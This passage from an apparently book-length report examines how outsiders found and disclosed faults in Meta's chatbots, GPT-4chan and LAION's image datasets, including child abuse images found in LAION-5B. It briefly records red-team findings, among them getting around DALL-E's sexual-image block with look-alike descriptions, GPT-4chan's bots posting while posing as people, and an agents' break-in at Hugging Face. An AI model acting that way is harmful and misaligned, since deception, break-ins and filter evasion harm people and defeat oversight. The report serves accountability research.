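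Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, responded on 8 August in a note added to the launch announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She called some of the replies "painful to see" but argued that public demonstrations were necessary for building robust chatbots. Users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 replies as inappropriate, fewer than 300. The announcement itself had given a rate of 0.16%.

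Both figures depend on users choosing to press a button. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Xu, Ju and colleagues checked how well that worked. They examined about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months and had three paid raters judge each reply in a sample. They classed a conversation as adversarial if an automated filter flagged more than 5% of its messages, and as ordinary otherwise.

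| Conversations | Replies users flagged as inappropriate | Replies raters judged inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.099% | 0.59% |
| Adversarial | 0.104% | 2.4% |
| All | 0.10% | 1.1% |

Users had flagged replies about one-tenth as often as raters found them inappropriate. At the raters' rate, BlenderBot 3 had given roughly 30,000 inappropriate replies in that period. Raters judged the chatbot's behaviour about four times worse in adversarial conversations than in others, but users flagged it at nearly the same rate in both. Users who are trying to provoke an insult probably have little reason to flag it. Raters also judged that 46% of the replies users had flagged as inappropriate were good.

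Meta's early figures were therefore a count of complaints and a poor estimate of how often the chatbot misbehaved. Publishing them was still better than silence, because Meta later released the data anyone would need to improve on them. In 2023 it published 353,000 conversations containing 6.2 million messages. The users had agreed to terms that allowed this, and Meta had removed identifying details. Xu and colleagues used the conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Raters judged 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3%.

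Meta also let anyone download the code, the datasets and smaller versions of the model, and researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for the largest version. But it made users of the demonstration website promise not to provoke offensive statements on purpose. Red teamers do this as part of their work, so an outsider who followed the rules could not have tested the website properly.

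### Galactica: Meta removes the demonstration but not the model

Meta launched Galactica on 15 November 2022, according to Al-Sibai's *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers*. Meta had trained the model on scientific text, including 48 million papers, and advertised that it could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. Meta removed the public demonstration on 17 November. BlenderBot 3 was still online and collecting conversations after that date.

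Scientists had found that Galactica cited papers that did not exist and attributed them to real scientists. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tested it and wrote on Twitter that its answers were "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative", Vice reported. He feared an era of "deep scientific fakes". Another researcher, Willie Agnew, noticed that the demonstration returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", apparently because Meta's filters blocked whole fields of study to avoid offence.

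Academics writing in The Conversation added that only an expert could tell whether one of Galactica's summaries was correct, so the summaries were useless to the people who needed them. They also worried that fraudsters would use Galactica to mass-produce papers and overwhelm the volunteers who review for journals. It was easy to confirm that Galactica invented citations, but three days of public use could not show whether a flood of fraudulent papers would follow.

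Meta thanked the community for its feedback and said it had "paused" the demonstration. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it". Pineau later told VentureBeat (2023) that Meta had removed the demonstration so that people would not be misled into relying on it. In Pineau's view, Galactica had always been a research project, but the public had treated it as a product.

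A member of the Galactica team gave a less flattering explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reposted. The team member said that the team had only eight people, was overstretched, and released a "base model without checks", meaning one without further training to improve its behavior. The team had put four warnings about invented facts on the page and hoped to learn which scientific questions people would ask. The warnings were accurate, but they did not help readers tell which sentences were false.

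The weights were still available in July 2026, when Hugging Face's download page for the largest version, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, offered them under a non-commercial licence and listed 701 downloads in the previous month. The page carries a warning that the model often makes things up. Hugging Face had also offered a box for trying the model in a web browser, but a staff member disabled it the day after Meta removed the demonstration, according to Hugging Face records.

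Removing the website made sense if the aim was to protect casual users, who were the most likely to believe a false summary and the least able to run the model themselves. It did little to stop fraudsters with some technical skill, who could still download the weights. It also made the model harder to examine for scientists who could recognise a false citation in their field but could not run a large model.

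It was partly reasonable to treat the two chatbots differently. Meta had presented BlenderBot 3 as research and entertainment, and most people can recognise an antisemitic remark. It had presented Galactica as a scientific tool, and readers could easily miss its mistakes. But Meta had also given BlenderBot 3 a feedback button and published the results, so it could answer critics with a number, however flawed. It gave no comparable figure for how often Galactica's demonstration had misled people.

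The removal benefited the public less than the critics may have hoped. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented facts, as OpenAI openly acknowledged. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Meta became more careful about access. When it released its Llama model in February 2023, researchers had to fill out a form to get the weights, which someone leaked about a week later. LeCun blamed the restriction on the reaction to Galactica, saying that people had thrown "vitriol" at the company. This is only one executive's explanation, but it fits the concern that public anger over a fault can lead a developer to share less.

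### GPT-4chan: a model built to be offensive

Anthropic and Meta were trying to reduce harmful outputs, but Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher who makes YouTube videos, deliberately trained a model on harmful text. He further trained GPT-J, an open-weight language model, on a public dataset of posts made from 2016 to 2019 on 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, gives a detailed account of what followed.

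Kilcher set up bots that used the model, called GPT-4chan, to post on the same board while posing as people. The bots wrote more than 30,000 posts over a few days. On 3 June 2022 Kilcher published a video about the experiment and put the weights on Hugging Face, with a warning that the model was very likely to produce hate speech. In one sense this was full disclosure, since the warning told readers what outputs to expect.

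Much of the argument took place in KCramer's *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page. KCramer accepted training and testing such a model but not letting it post unsupervised. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, also accepted building and testing it, but objected that the bots had exposed teenagers to harmful content without their knowledge, which no ethics board would have approved, and that anyone could now download the model. Medical researchers already had a better system for sensitive datasets, in which applicants describe their project and sign an agreement before they get access.

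Kilcher challenged the critics to name one concrete harm from releasing GPT-4chan that would not have been possible with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. He also told journalists that the bots were a "prank" on a board where people expect bots and foul language, and pointed out that the bots' code remained private.

The comparison with other models is partly persuasive, because both GPT-J and the 4chan posts were already public. But training and testing a model takes time and skill, and the finished weights saved others that work. *The Gradient* also rejected the demand for a documented victim. A few days without a known case of harm are weak evidence about a tool that people can use for years.

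Kilcher's other defence was that GPT-4chan was more truthful than the much larger GPT-3, according to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. As The Gradient explained, all of these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version because they had learned the misconceptions. Further training on almost anything could remove some of them and raise a model's score towards chance. The result revealed a flaw in the test. That was useful to know, but Kilcher could have published the result without publishing the weights.

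Hugging Face at first kept the model available but disabled the box for trying it in a browser. Its chief executive disapproved of the bots but thought the model could help researchers study a part of the web that already ends up in many training datasets. After further complaints, the company hurriedly built a way to restrict access, and soon afterwards blocked downloads entirely. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one user had placed a copy on the Internet Archive. *The Gradient* assumed that most of the downloaders were not academics, but they can't be identified from the download count.

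Later in June, hundreds of AI researchers signed a letter by Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford that condemned the "deployment" of GPT-4chan. Dustin Tran of Google Brain also opposed the model's unrestricted deployment but called a mass letter against one independent researcher "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*.

The most careful critics therefore accepted both the dataset and the study of a model trained on it, but objected to the 30,000 posts and to unrestricted access to the weights. A norm of publishing harmful findings requires neither. Kilcher could have published the test scores, some sample outputs and a description of the training, and shared the weights with researchers on request, as Kilcher did with the records of the bots' conversations.

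Ganguli and colleagues cited GPT-4chan when weighing whether to release their red-team data, as evidence that an independent developer can fairly easily build a harmful model from public material. That makes the danger of publishing such data more credible, but it also means that withholding one more dataset would not have prevented such models.

### How outsiders report faults

In all these cases, someone outside the company could find a flaw just by using the system but had no standard way to report it. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and coordinated disclosure, the computer security practice of first telling those who can fix a flaw.

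*FLARE-AI* (2026), a later proposal for a reporting system, defines a flaw broadly as any conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system. This includes an invented citation as well as a security hole. According to *FLARE-AI*, even experienced researchers have trouble finding out where to report a flaw, and whoever receives a report usually doesn't pass it on. Because the same attack often works on several companies' models, the finder may have to contact each company separately. Dataset publishers need timely reports too, and LAION later complained that it was told late about illegal images in its dataset.

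Legal protection matters because developers' terms often forbid what an auditor has to do, as Meta's did for BlenderBot 3. A researcher who breaks those terms can lose an account or face a lawsuit. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that developers' policies often discouraged it.

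The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking criminal charges against good-faith security researchers. But testing a chatbot for bias may not count as security research, and the announcement did not stop companies from closing researchers' accounts. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, introduced a standard promise that organisations can make to people who test their AI systems in good faith (HackerOne, 2026). The promise also covers research on safety and unexpected behaviour, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. The framework is voluntary, so it protects researchers only from organisations that adopt it, and its launch does not show that any leading AI developer has adopted it.

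Large developers have more often invited outsiders to test their models. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic gave models to government researchers, who found previously unknown vulnerabilities. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's work with outside experts since 2022. These experts discovered, for example, that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. They also got around the image generator DALL-E's block on sexual pictures by describing things that look similar, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release.

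Such testing finds real faults early enough to fix them. But even when testers get open-ended instructions, OpenAI's own teams usually set the first priorities, and OpenAI decides who takes part and which version of the model they see. It then publishes selected details in the report that accompanies each model. Readers of those reports learn less than readers of Anthropic's 2022 dataset, who could look through thousands of failed and successful attacks and draw their own conclusions.

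Staff who work with outside evaluators can also come into conflict with their employer over what they share. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said that they had violated policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the evaluation group OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

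## LAION's image datasets, 2021 to 2023: what auditors found when they chose the questions

The outsiders who tested chatbots in 2022 could see the models' outputs but not their training data. In image research, outsiders have often been able to examine the training data because several groups published large image datasets.

### Slurs that stayed in public view for twelve years

In 2008 researchers at MIT and New York University published 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset for teaching programs to recognise objects. They took about 75,000 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, searched for each one on image search engines, and shrank the resulting pictures to 32 by 32 pixels. They labelled each picture with the noun they had searched for. Some of the labels were slurs because WordNet contains slurs.

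Twelve years later, *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) pointed out the offensive labels in 80 Million Tiny Images. Nearly 2,000 images were labeled with a slur for Black people, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". Academic papers had cited the dataset more than 1,700 times, but Prabhu and Birhane wrote that nobody had ever audited it.

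The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020) recounts that the creators apologised and withdrew the dataset soon after The Register, a technology news site, alerted MIT. They asked researchers to delete their copies. Dan Robitzki of Futurism wrote that Antonio Torralba, one of the creators, at first spoke of taking the dataset offline to remove the offending parts. The team then made the withdrawal permanent because the images were too numerous to check and too small for people to recognise reliably.

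That explains why the team could not clean the images, but not why the labels went unnoticed. Anyone with the file could have compared the labels with a list of slurs in a few minutes. Publication made the fault easy to find but gave nobody a reason to look. A single check in 2008 might not have been enough, since labels can become offensive as social norms change, as *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) notes about this case.

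The team could also have repaired the labels. In 2019, the creators of ImageNet, a 14-million-image dataset that also takes its labels from WordNet, reviewed its 2,832 categories of people. VentureBeat reported that they judged 1,593 of them potentially offensive and planned to remove those categories. Prabhu and Birhane had suggested a similar review for 80 Million Tiny Images.

Prabhu and Birhane's audit of ImageNet found pictures of women whom strangers had photographed on beaches without consent, a problem that better labels would not solve. Using a commercial search engine for faces, they could easily identify many of these women, including teachers, medical professionals and professors. A blackmailer could have run the same search. They alerted the dataset's curators but did not disclose the number or location of the pictures, to avoid drawing attention to them.

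### How LAION built its datasets

LAION is a nonprofit, staffed largely by volunteers, that publishes datasets for training AI. In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, and DALL-E, which draws images from text. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs. It released versions of CLIP but kept the pairs private, and LAION began by trying to replace them.

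Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, described how LAION collected a substitute of the same size:

1. LAION started from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the public web. It extracted links to images that came with alt text, the description that a web page supplies for people who cannot see the picture. This text became the caption.
2. It downloaded the images and dropped duplicates, captions of fewer than five characters and image files under 5 kilobytes.
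3. CLIP converted each image and each caption into a list of numbers, here called u and v. LAION computed their cosine similarity, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is higher when CLIP judges that the two match. It dropped every pair below 0.3, a cut-off it had chosen by looking at examples.
4. It used CLIP again to tag images as sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" (NSFW), and dropped suspect images that seemed to involve children or animals. These filters did not catch everything, and in 2023 researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, the successor dataset.

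The result, LAION-400M, had about 413 million image-caption pairs. LAION published the links and captions but not the images, which remained under their owners' copyright. However, *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) presented a free tool that could download 100 million of the images in 20 hours on one computer.

LAION-5B followed in March 2022 with 5.85 billion image-text pairs, of which 2.3 billion had English captions. LAION lowered the similarity cut-off to 0.28 for English and 0.26 for everything else, but still discarded about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. It tagged potentially offensive images but left them in, partly so that researchers could study how to clean such data.

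LAION defended publication as a way to find faults. Beaumont (2022) argued in *LAION-5B*, the announcement of the dataset, that dangers "may stay unreported or unnoticed" when only a small community can work with the data. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) went further in the academic paper of the same name, writing that the release gave the community its first opportunity to "audit and refine a dataset of this magnitude".

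They also recommended the dataset for academic research only, but this was just advice, since the licence on the links and captions allowed any use, including commercial use. Stability AI, one of the project's sponsors, offered the public Stable Diffusion, which was trained on parts of LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues noted that Google had used part of LAION-400M for its unreleased Imagen.

LAION had itself checked 3,456 samples from LAION-400M by hand and found 12 (0.35%) that were NSFW, only four of which its automatic tag had caught. Schuhmann nevertheless concluded that the overall rate, under 1%, was low enough to make this "not an issue". The sample does support a low rate, but 0.35% of the whole dataset would be about 1.4 million images. LAION had also estimated only how common such images were on average, without examining which searches would return them or whom they showed.

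### Pornographic results for ordinary words

LAION released LAION-400M with a web page where anyone could search the images. Users soon complained that harmless searches returned pornography. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe investigated these complaints in *Multimodal datasets* (2021), using the version of the page online on 12 September 2021, about three weeks after LAION announced the dataset.

The auditors chose search terms with no sexual meaning, including adjectives such as "big" and "small", family words such as "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother), and words describing people, such as "Asian", "Nigerian" and "Latina". All of these returned images from pornographic websites. The results included scenes of rape and doctored pictures of female celebrities. Other searches, such as "CEO" and "terrorist", returned pictures that the auditors considered stereotyped.

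The search page ran on CLIP, so CLIP might have associated these words with pornography even where the captions did not. The images were in the dataset either way, but the searches could not show how closely the words and images were associated in the dataset itself. So the auditors downloaded all the captions and links and searched them as plain text. They counted the captions that contained a given word, then counted how many of those also had a term such as "porn", "sex", "adult" or "hot" in the caption or the link.

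| Word | Captions with the word | Of these, with a sexual term | Of those, tagged NSFW by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 (1%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 (10%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 (9%) |

The percentages are rough, because "hot" and "adult" occur in plenty of innocent captions, and a search that counts parts of words would also match "hot" in "photo" and "hotel". Birhane and colleagues acknowledged that the task needed much more sophisticated methods. Even so, LAION's tag looks unreliable, since for "Desi" it rated 79% of the captions with a sexual term as unlikely to be NSFW.

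These figures are consistent with LAION's estimate of under 1%, because the three words together account for about 25,000 suspect pairs out of 413 million. The average over the whole dataset can be low even when pornography dominates the results for particular groups of women. LAION's random check had almost no chance of revealing this, because a sample of 3,456 pairs would contain, on average, only 0.3 captions with the word "Desi". The auditors found the pattern because they suspected it and knew which words to try.

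The auditors also examined the CLIP-based filter used to select the dataset. They gave CLIP a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions. The caption calling her an astronaut scored 0.28, and one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. LAION's cut-off was 0.3, so it would have dropped the accurate pair and kept the other. Barack Obama's official portrait passed with a caption falsely saying he was born in Kenya, but failed with a factual one. The auditors wrote these captions themselves, so the test shows that the filter could score a false or demeaning caption above an accurate one, but not how often it did.

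Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that such findings had motivated better tagging of inappropriate content and a filter for watermarks in LAION-5B. This was the next release, and the changes came within about half a year of the audit. The watermark filter had little to do with the harms in the audit, but the new tag was an improvement. It gave each image a score from 0 to 1, so users could choose their own cut-off, and it agreed with human judgement on 96% of 3,000 test images.

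The auditors had suggested that such datasets might be released under a restrictive licence, for non-commercial research only, while others studied and cleaned them. LAION instead released LAION-5B, which was 14 times as large as its predecessor, under the same permissive licence. LAION only tagged the images, so each developer still had to decide whether to leave out the offensive ones.

### Whether hateful captions became more common with scale

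Many AI researchers believed that a larger dataset could make up for carelessly chosen data, because good captions would outweigh bad ones. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested part of this belief by checking whether hateful text was rarer or more common in the captions of the English part of LAION-5B than in those of the smaller LAION-400M.

LAION had split its English data into 32 files for the smaller dataset and 128 for the larger. The auditors took 100,000 captions from each file, or 3.2 million and 12.8 million in all, less than 1% of either dataset. They ran the captions through pysentimiento, an open-source classifier that gives each text three probabilities: that it is hateful, that it targets particular people, and that it is aggressive. From these they calculated what they called the Hate Content Rate:

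Hate Content Rate = 100 × (sampled captions that score above a threshold) ÷ (all sampled captions)

They calculated the rate for each type of text and for captions where at least one of the three scores exceeded the threshold. Their standard threshold was 0.5.

| | LAION-400M | English part of LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Captions sampled | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| Hate Content Rate at 0.5 | 0.298% | 0.344% |
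| 95% confidence interval | 0.292% to 0.304% | 0.341% to 0.347% |
| Implied number in the whole dataset | About 1.2 million | About 8 million |

According to the study's abstract, hateful content increased by nearly 12%. This relative increase is a cautious figure because it compares the bottom of the larger dataset's interval with the top of the smaller one's. Comparing the two rates directly, 0.298% and 0.344%, gives 15%. The absolute increase was 0.046 percentage points, or 46 captions per 100,000. At the most lenient threshold plotted, the rate for hateful text rose from about 0.6% to 0.7%. By every one of these measures, more than 99% of the captions in each dataset passed.

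The number of hateful captions grew from about 1.2 million to 8 million, far more than the rate did. Most of the increase came from the larger dataset's size, since it would have held about 6.9 million such captions even if the rate had stayed at 0.298%. The higher rate added only about 1.1 million. A developer who filters captions needs to know the total, and the auditors warned that projecting it from the smaller dataset would underestimate it. Estimates of WebText's toxicity based on OpenWebText had also been too low.

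The increase is very unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. Rates in the 32 files of LAION-400M all fell between 0.26% and 0.33%, and those in the 128 larger files between 0.30% and 0.38%. It is less clear that scale caused the increase. LAION had loosened its similarity cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28, and the auditors said this might explain it. They also suspected that LAION had drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl to find more pairs. LAION published the similarity score of every pair, so anyone could test the first explanation by recounting only the English pairs that score at least 0.3 and checking whether the increase disappears.

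The results also depend on a single classifier. Its developers had trained it to detect misogyny and racism, and the auditors knew of no research on how its accuracy varied by topic or kind of English. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to a caption that was a headline claiming President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers would call hostile politics rather than hate speech. The narrow confidence intervals do not account for misclassification. So few captions exceeded the threshold that if the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless caption in a thousand, those mistakes would make up a third of the rate for LAION-400M.

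The classifier's mistakes could have produced the increase if the larger dataset had a larger share of the kinds of caption that confuse it, but not if the mistakes were equally common in both datasets. Birhane and colleagues asked others to repeat the count with different classifiers, and published their code and results for that purpose.

### A filter that never read the captions

LAION's improved tag did little about hateful captions because it was based only on the image. The classifier used CLIP's numerical description of the image to estimate how likely it was to be unsafe, so a caption about sexual violence next to an inoffensive photograph of a woman would pass. The auditors found captions like this among the pairs tagged as safe.

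The auditors measured how often unsafe images also had hateful captions. About 6% of the images that LAION's tag rated unsafe had captions that were probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the images it rated safe. Hateful captions were therefore much more common among unsafe images, but safe images were so much more numerous that they had most of the hateful captions. Removing every image rated unsafe would have lowered the rate of hateful captions only from about 0.34% to 0.24%.

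The 2021 audit had already described offensive captions on harmless images and recommended filtering pictures and text together, as Google had done for an earlier dataset, Conceptual Captions. LAION's response dealt with the images, and the 2023 audit measured the problems that remained in the text. A developer who read only LAION's documentation would have learned that about 3% of the images in LAION-5B were unsafe, but not that the text also needed checking.

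Text filters make mistakes too, as Perspective API did with writing by and about minorities. The 2023 study recommended publishing the raw scores of several text and image detectors and letting users choose the cut-offs. A developer whose program illustrates children's stories could then filter more strictly than one whose program generates stock photographs. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement about what is offensive, but it relies on developers to use the scores.

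### Audits that came after the models

LAION correctly predicted that outsiders would find problems. In 2021 it took them weeks, compared with twelve years for 80 Million Tiny Images. They may have been faster partly because LAION published a search page with the data, so people could come across problems without downloading anything. Prabhu and Birhane had also spent the previous year on similar datasets.

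Developers used the data despite the quick audit. By the end of March 2022, Beaumont could list five papers whose models had learned from LAION-400M, including the one that introduced the method behind Stable Diffusion. The study of hateful captions appeared in 2023, after the public had been using Stable Diffusion for more than a year, so its results could help developers clean the data only for later models. If LAION had released the data to auditors some months before developers, LAION-5B's tags might have covered captions from the start.

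Collecting data is also cheaper than checking it, and an open release lets anyone do the checking but provides no funding for it. In 2021 LAION told donors that $5,000 would pay for at least another billion pairs. The auditors needed 6.2 terabytes of storage just to download the English part of LAION-5B, and could afford to analyse only a sample. In 2021 they had also looked through violent and pornographic images by hand. They worked away from their offices so that colleagues would not see the screen, and reported nausea and headaches.

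The same auditors still defended open data. In 2021 they commended LAION for letting outsiders see the kind of dataset that large companies keep private, and in 2023 they called open access a "crucial prerequisite" for independent audits. They could learn much less from closed datasets. They noted that part of one CLIP model seemed to respond to pornographic images, which suggested that OpenAI's private data contained some, but they could not count them. In 2020, Prabhu and Birhane had found photographs of children, used without consent, in a public dataset from Google. They suspected that JFT-300M, the company's much larger private dataset, had the same problem, but they had no way to check.

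The auditors could praise openness and still criticise LAION, because they objected mainly to how it had collected the data. LAION had gathered whatever pictures it found on the web, without asking the people in them, and left users to filter the results. A company that did this in private would wrong those people just as much, and anyone else would be less likely to notice. But publication adds a risk, because it gives strangers an index of pictures that might otherwise be hard to find. Deleting a photograph from a website breaks the link in LAION's dataset but doesn't remove the copies that researchers and companies have already downloaded. The research-only licence that the auditors proposed would have reduced the number of such copies but, as they acknowledged, would not have given the people in the pictures any say.

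## LAION-5B, 2023 to 2024: child abuse images found, and the dataset withdrawn and cleaned

By the autumn of 2023 auditors had found pornography and hateful captions in LAION's datasets, but none had established whether the links in LAION-5B led to photographs of children being sexually abused. People who worked with the data suspected that they did, but few could check, because possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most countries. David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies harm from online technology, worked out how to count such images without looking at them. He published the results on 20 December 2023 in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), the day after LAION took the dataset offline.

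### Counting images that researchers may not view

Because LAION-5B lists web addresses instead of storing pictures, Thiel could have a picture fetched and checked without anyone at Stanford seeing it. He explained the procedure to Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023):

1. Thiel started with the entries that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe.
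2. He sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces a picture to a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. This is a perceptual fingerprint, which means that similar pictures get similar fingerprints.
3. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff may lawfully view such material, looked at the matches. It removed false alarms and set aside pictures in which it could not judge the person's age.
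4. Thiel used CLIP's numerical descriptions of the confirmed images to find the entries most like them, and sent those to PhotoDNA as well.

PhotoDNA recognises only images that somebody has already reported. To find unreported ones, Thiel ran other suspicious pictures through a classifier made by Thorn, a child safety organisation, and passed the highest-scoring results to C3P. He also compared cryptographic fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that collects reports of such material. These fingerprints match only if two files are identical in every bit.

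In one part of the dataset, the fourth step led from 27 confirmed images to 2,773 similar entries, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of them, or about one in 22. The 88 matches came from 43 different images, some of which appeared as many as eight times. A model is more likely to reproduce an image that appears often in its training data.

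The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). The team found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them. Some of the rest may also have shown abuse, because C3P confirmed matches "where possible", according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

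The figure of 1,008 is a reliable minimum because trained people looked at the images. It is a poor estimate of the total because about 30% of the addresses Thiel checked no longer worked, and he expected abuse images to vanish from the web faster than other pictures. His search also depended on LAION's classifier to pick out likely entries, and on lists that are never complete. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number might be two to five times what he found.

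### Why a random sample would have missed them

With 1,008 validated links among about 5.85 billion entries, somebody picking entries at random would meet one in roughly every 5.8 million. The chance that a sample of 100,000 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/5,800,000)^100,000 ≈ 1.7%

An auditor would need to check about 17 million random entries in LAION-5B to have a 95% chance of finding at least one confirmed child abuse image. LAION checked 3,456 images by hand in its earlier dataset, and a check of that size on LAION-5B would have had about a one in 1,700 chance of finding one. Even counting all 3,226 suspected images, the chance per entry is only one in 1.8 million.

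Checking every address was not practical either. Thiel told Hendrix that PhotoDNA accepts five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion addresses would take 37 years. He needed the full index to know where to look. He started with the unsafe scores, then used the image descriptions to find pictures similar to each one he confirmed. A published sample of the data, like the small part of WebText that OpenAI released, would probably have contained no abuse images or images similar to them.

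Access to a model would have helped even less. An image generator trained on legal pornography and ordinary photographs of children may be able to combine the two, so an abusive output does not prove that abuse images were in the training data. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), people generally explained such outputs this way before Thiel's study. The study concluded that the presence of abuse images in the training data probably had some effect on what the models could produce, though not necessarily a drastic one, and that repeated pictures of the same victims were a particular worry.

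### Earlier warnings, and why few people could follow them up

LAION knew of the risk from the start. In 2021 its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote on the group's public chat server that it had tried to remove such links but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". LAION's filter used CLIP and a list of keywords. Thiel thought some keywords made little sense, such as "underaged", a legal concept that an image model can hardly recognise. He told Hendrix that if LAION had consulted a child safety organisation, it could have removed every known abuse image while building the dataset.

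The paper describing LAION-5B then passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and won an award. Gupta (2024) writes in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* that reviewers had raised severe concerns about harmful and copyrighted material. The conference's ethics reviewers still recommended acceptance, partly because the dataset would spread anyway. It probably would have, but this reasoning left nobody responsible for checking the dataset.

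In August 2022 somebody reported an entry whose caption seemed to refer to paedophilia to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset. One of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. Developers were also flagging some of the images in online forums from April 2023, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had criticised the seven-month wait, found another suspicious caption and alerted Thiel. Stanford then tested a first sample with PhotoDNA and found no matches, but Thiel kept looking.

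Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, responded to Champandard's complaints by writing that people had spent much time and energy searching for CSAM and had found none. With only one such entry in millions, an unsystematic search could easily go on for months without finding any.

The law discouraged a better search. In the United States it is a federal crime to view, search for or possess child abuse images, and 404 Media reported that this applies even to accidental possession. Most American institutions, including Thiel's, may not open a suspicious picture to check what it shows. Thiel said anyone who came across an abuse image would have had to report it. As a result, people passed on anecdotes about the dataset, but nobody counted how many abuse images it contained.

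A few organisations and researchers have permission. C3P works under Canadian law, which makes exceptions for research. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and has them taken down, has an agreement with the Crown Prosecution Service. Two forensics researchers at Purdue University in Indiana have law enforcement status and do such work in a locked, monitored room on police premises. Bryce Westlake, an American academic in the field, sends some of his work to colleagues in Canada.

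Westlake also suspected that dataset makers would rather not know about the problem. If they drew attention to it, they would have to act, and the public would expect them to remove every abuse image, which he thought impossible. The norm of publishing harmful findings is meant to change this incentive, but here developers risk prosecution as well as embarrassment. The law also limits what releasing data can achieve. Anyone could inspect LAION's index, but only a handful of organisations could lawfully confirm which entries led to child abuse images.

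### Whether Stanford should have told LAION first

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and the older LAION-400M on 19 December 2023. LAION (2023) said that day that the withdrawal was temporary and that it was acting out of "an abundance of caution". It later urged everyone with a copy of LAION-5B to delete it or remove the suspect links.

The following August, LAION (2024) complained that it had heard of the study from Bloomberg only one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. LAION argued that Stanford should have followed coordinated disclosure, as is normal for security flaws. Gizmodo reported that LAION acted after receiving an advance copy of the study. Both accounts could be true if a journalist supplied the copy.

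Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not communicated with LAION before the release, and added that Stanford did not intend the study as "some kind of gotcha". Stanford had, however, reported the addresses to NCMEC and C3P, which can ask the websites to take the pictures down.

There is a good case for that choice. LAION could delete a link only from its own copy of the index, but when a website deletes the picture itself, the link stops working in every copy of LAION-5B. The slow response to the 2022 report also gave Stanford some reason to doubt that a private warning would have much effect.

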